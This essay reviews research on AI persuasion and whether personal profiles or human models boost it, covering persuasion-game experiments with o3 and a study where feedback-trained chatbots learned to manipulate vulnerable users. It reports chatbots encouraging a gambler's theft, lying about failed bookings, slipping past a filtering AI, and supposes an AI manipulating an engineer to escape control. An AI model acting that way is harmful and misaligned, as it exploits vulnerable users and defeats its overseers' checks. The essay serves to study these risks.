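There are $9^n$ possible sequences of picks, and $7^n$ of them avoid both harmful facts. Subtracting $6^n$ for each useful fact removes the sequences that leave it out. This subtracts the sequences that leave out both useful facts twice, so adding $5^n$ restores one copy. Divided by $9^n$, the result peaks at about 7.5%, when *n* is 6.

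In the first version, the target was a bot with assigned values. It answered questions about its knowledge and values but never volunteered anything. In some games the persuader could see this information from the start, and in others it had to ask. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games when it could see the information. When it had to ask, it did not beat chance by a statistically significant margin.

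In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with o3, a newer OpenAI model from April 2025. They then replaced the bot with people who acted out the assigned values, and later with people who had their own preferences. The table shows how often the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | Persuader | Persuader could see the target's knowledge and values | Persuader had to find out |
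|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 65% | 6% |
| Bot | Human | 22% | 29% |
| Person playing a role | o3 | 66% | 51% |
| Person playing a role | Human | 35% | 34% |
| Person with own preferences | o3 | 94% | 43% |
| Person with own preferences | Human | 54% | 37% |

(In the last two rows, the persuader saw the person's answers to a few survey questions on the topic.)

The jump from 43% to 94% is by far the largest benefit of knowing a real person's mind in any of these experiments. But the result is fragile, because it rests on 23 games without the information and 18 with it. The researchers excluded more than half of the experiment's games because the target's first choice didn't fit the values inferred from the survey. When they relaxed this rule, o3's gain was no longer significant. With role-players, the gain was 15 points, with an interval from −7 to 36 by a rough calculation that treats the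 games as independent.

If the jump is real, it could be so much bigger than the gain in the British study because the information was more relevant. The persuader knew what the person wanted from a set of unfamiliar proposals and controlled most of the facts the person lacked. In an argument about building on the green belt, people bring their own facts and often a settled opinion.

The same experiments also show how much persuasion is possible without such knowledge. When o3 had to find out what people with their own preferences thought, it asked about their knowledge or values an average of only 0.6 times per game and stated 5.1 facts, yet it won 43% of those games. o3 won 66% of its games against people with their own preferences, but Moore and colleagues calculated that the same information would have persuaded the bot in only 12% of them. People may have volunteered what they wanted,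 changed their minds about what mattered, or been impressed by a lot of facts.

Moore and colleagues conclude that an AI can persuade people without planning around what they think. This weakens the case for a link between human models and persuasive power. But their results also suggest that o3's weakness was finding out what people think, since it used that information well once it had it. A model that asked better questions might get the benefit of that information without anyone giving it a profile.

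### From argument to manipulation

The game comes closer to manipulation than most of the experiments do, because the persuader wins by withholding facts from a bot that would reject the proposal if it knew everything. Most of the other experiments can't separate how much knowing the target helps honest argument from how much it helps deception or pressure.

Knowledge of the target might matter less for manipulation. A false statistic can mislead people the AI knows nothing about, and models that could invent evidence were very good at raising belief in conspiracy theories. But manipulation can also exploit weaknesses that only some people have. Encouragement to place one more bet works mainly on people who gamble, whereas a good argument for a fuel tax may work on nearly everyone.

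Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a company trains a chatbot to earn its users' approval. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training. In one scenario, it acted as a therapist for people with problems such as smoking, gambling or anger, and received notes on each person's job, history and character. A second copy of Llama simulated each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to write more like the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and less like the lowest-rated sixteenth.

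Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful impulses. The notes described them as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. The rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called the plan "clever" and gave advice on how to avoid getting caught.

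Knowing the user matters here because it makes manipulation pay. Suppose a harmful reply earns *a* extra points of approval from a gameable user and loses *b* points with anyone else, and that a share *p* of users are gameable. If the chatbot can't tell them apart, harmful replies raise its average rating only when:

$$pa > (1 - p)b$$

If 2% of users are gameable, *a* would have to be more than 49 times *b*. If the chatbot can tell who is gameable, it gains from any positive *a*, because it can give the harmful replies only to those users.

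The chatbot used the notes to choose whom to manipulate, whereas the persuasion experiments measured whether a profile made a message work better on average. An average could easily miss targeted harm. If an AI moved 2% of people by 20 points and left everyone else alone, the average effect would be 0.4 points, about the same as the gain from personal data in the British study. Nothing suggests that this happened in the British study, but the small average doesn't rule it out.

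Targeting also made the harm harder to detect. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training data didn't reduce the harm much. In another scenario, where the chatbot booked tickets with a faulty tool, the researchers used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. This resembles Kumar and Garrabrant's concern about audits, since the filtering favored behavior that the second AI didn't recognize as harmful.

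Williams and colleagues built the vulnerability into their simulated users. The gamblers approved of bad advice because their instructions told them to, so the study can't show how many real people would do the same, or how far a chatbot could change what they do. Williams and colleagues argue that their result needs only a small minority of users to behave this way, which is plausible for a service with millions of users. The study does show how training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone asking for it.

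### A profile is not a human model

Even if all these results held for real people, they would not show what would happen without human models. Llama had learned about gambling, shame and flattery from human writing before it received notes on a pharmacist, and GPT-4 and o3 had learned from human writing too. Withholding a profile removes a few facts about one person, but the model can still use everything it has learned about people in general.

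| | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| AI trained on human writing | Generic message or conversation | Personalized message or conversation |
| AI without a human model | Not tested | Not tested |

The experiments compare the two cells in the top row. The case against human models depends on the difference between the rows, which nobody has measured.

Small effects of personal data don't show that human models are harmless. Personal data may add little because the AI's general knowledge is already so good. An AI that has read thousands of arguments about fuel taxes doesn't need a profile to guess that a rural driver might complain about the buses.

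Large effects wouldn't show that removing human models makes an AI safe, either. Even if profiles doubled every chatbot's persuasive effect, a chatbot without them would still be as persuasive as generic chatbots are today. In the British study, the generic chatbot moved people by 8.5 points without any personal data.

Differences between models are slightly more informative, but they have other causes too. In the British study, models trained with more computing power were more persuasive. Such a model presumably contains more information about people, but it also contains more facts about housing policy and writes better. Nobody has worked out how much of the gain comes from each.

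Han, Liu and You (2025) came closer to changing the human model itself in *ToMAP*. They had a small language model consider possible objections to its claim, and trained a separate module to predict how much its opponent agreed with each one. The system beat much larger models such as GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4%. This suggests that a better model of an opponent can make up for a large gap in general ability. But the opponents were other language models, which may be persuaded by different things than people are. The small model also still had its general knowledge of humans.

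A full test would need an AI that knows the subject and writes equally well but knows much less about people. It is hard to see how anyone could build one, because models learn to write from text that people wrote for each other. Researchers could perhaps weaken a model's ability to predict people's reactions while leaving its knowledge of policy intact, then check both with separate tests before measuring persuasion.

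### Would withholding human models remove the power?

An AI that does only mathematics and has never seen human writing would be a poor manipulator. It wouldn't know that it had an audience or how to talk to one. The fourth claim is plausible for such systems. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training AI in artificial virtual environments instead of on human text and video, and mention theorem proving and very precise manufacturing as tasks that don't depend on people.

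Kumar and Garrabrant also describe several ways knowledge about people could get back into an AI designed to work without it. A transit system has to suit its passengers, so even the description of the task contains information about them. Puzzles reveal something about whoever designed them. And if people inspect an AI's work, reject what looks bad and adjust the system until the work looks good, the process favors work that fools them, even if nothing in the AI represents a human. They consider this pressure weaker than the pressure from an AI that models its inspectors directly.

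Williams and colleagues provide some evidence that such knowledge can return through feedback. In follow-up tests, half of the users were gameable. In one version, the only sign of which users were gameable was that they liked red things, while the others liked blue ones. The chatbot learned to manipulate the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described gameable users as gullible. Perhaps the word "gullible" had made it more careful. No theory of psychology links liking red to bad judgment, so the chatbot must have picked up the connection from the ratings alone.

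In another version, gameable users opened with the same messages as other users, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Withholding the notes therefore made the targeting less accurate but didn't prevent it.

This suggests keeping information about individuals away from any system that learns from their approval, a more modest precaution than building AI without human models. Williams and colleagues point out that companies usually train chatbots on ratings from paid workers about whom the model has no information. The model can therefore learn tricks that work on those workers on average, but not tricks tailored to each of them. A company could keep that separation without giving up human models, although the identical openings show that it would also have to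 consider what people reveal in conversation.

Giving up human models altogether would take away much more of an AI's usefulness. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it's unclear how to specify useful tasks, or put the results to good use, without an AI that understands what people want. A tutor or medical assistant that couldn't model what its user thinks would be almost useless. The case against human models is therefore strongest for AI that works on physics or engineering, and weakest for the assistants in these experiments.

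### Two readings of the small effects

One can read the results so far as reassuring. Researchers have tried tailoring messages to age, politics, personality, values and people's own reasons, which is most of what a real campaign could hope to know. In the British study, personal data added less than a point, even with a reward model to choose the replies. In the five-day study, people clearly noticed the personalization but felt no closer to the chatbots. Those whose chatbot had the survey data finished the study more comfortable asking human experts for advice than those with the generic chatbot.

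The best argument for this reading is that people may respond to messages in such similar ways that even perfect knowledge of each person would add little. A smarter AI could find a more persuasive message, but that message would be more persuasive to almost everyone, so the benefit of knowing the target would stay small however capable AI becomes.

The other reading is that these experiments used profiles with little information and models that had never learned to use it. Most profiles contained less about a person than a new colleague would learn in one conversation. Companies train their chatbots to be helpful, and adding a paragraph of personal facts to a prompt doesn't teach a chatbot which facts matter. The British reward model did learn from results, but it could only choose among similar replies. Yazan and colleagues also note that people mostly use chatbots for writing help, teaching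 and finding information, and that research on personalization in these areas is either absent or looked at something else.

This could change quickly. Williams and colleagues show that a few rounds of training were enough to make a safety-trained model treat vulnerable users differently. Jones and Bergen add that training a model directly on whether it persuades people could lead it to use methods its developers don't understand. People who respond similarly to arguments about housing policy may still differ greatly in what would make them lend money to a stranger or ignore a security rule.

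The two readings also concern different kinds of harm. A political campaign needs to move many people, so the average effect matters most. An AI that wanted to escape its developers' control might need to manipulate only one engineer with the right password. It could look for the most susceptible person and use whatever works on them. A gain of half a point across 707 political issues is therefore good evidence about political campaigns, but very weak evidence about whether an AI could manipulate that engineer.

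An experiment could help decide between the readings without training an AI to hurt anyone. Researchers could recruit smokers who want to quit and agree to share a year of conversations with their assistant. They would train two otherwise identical models, one with these histories and one without, and reward each for every week a person goes without cigarettes. If the model with the histories did no better after long training, it would be much harder to attribute the lack of benefit to thin profiles or untrained models. If it did far better, the same method could presumably be used to train a model to sell cigarettes.
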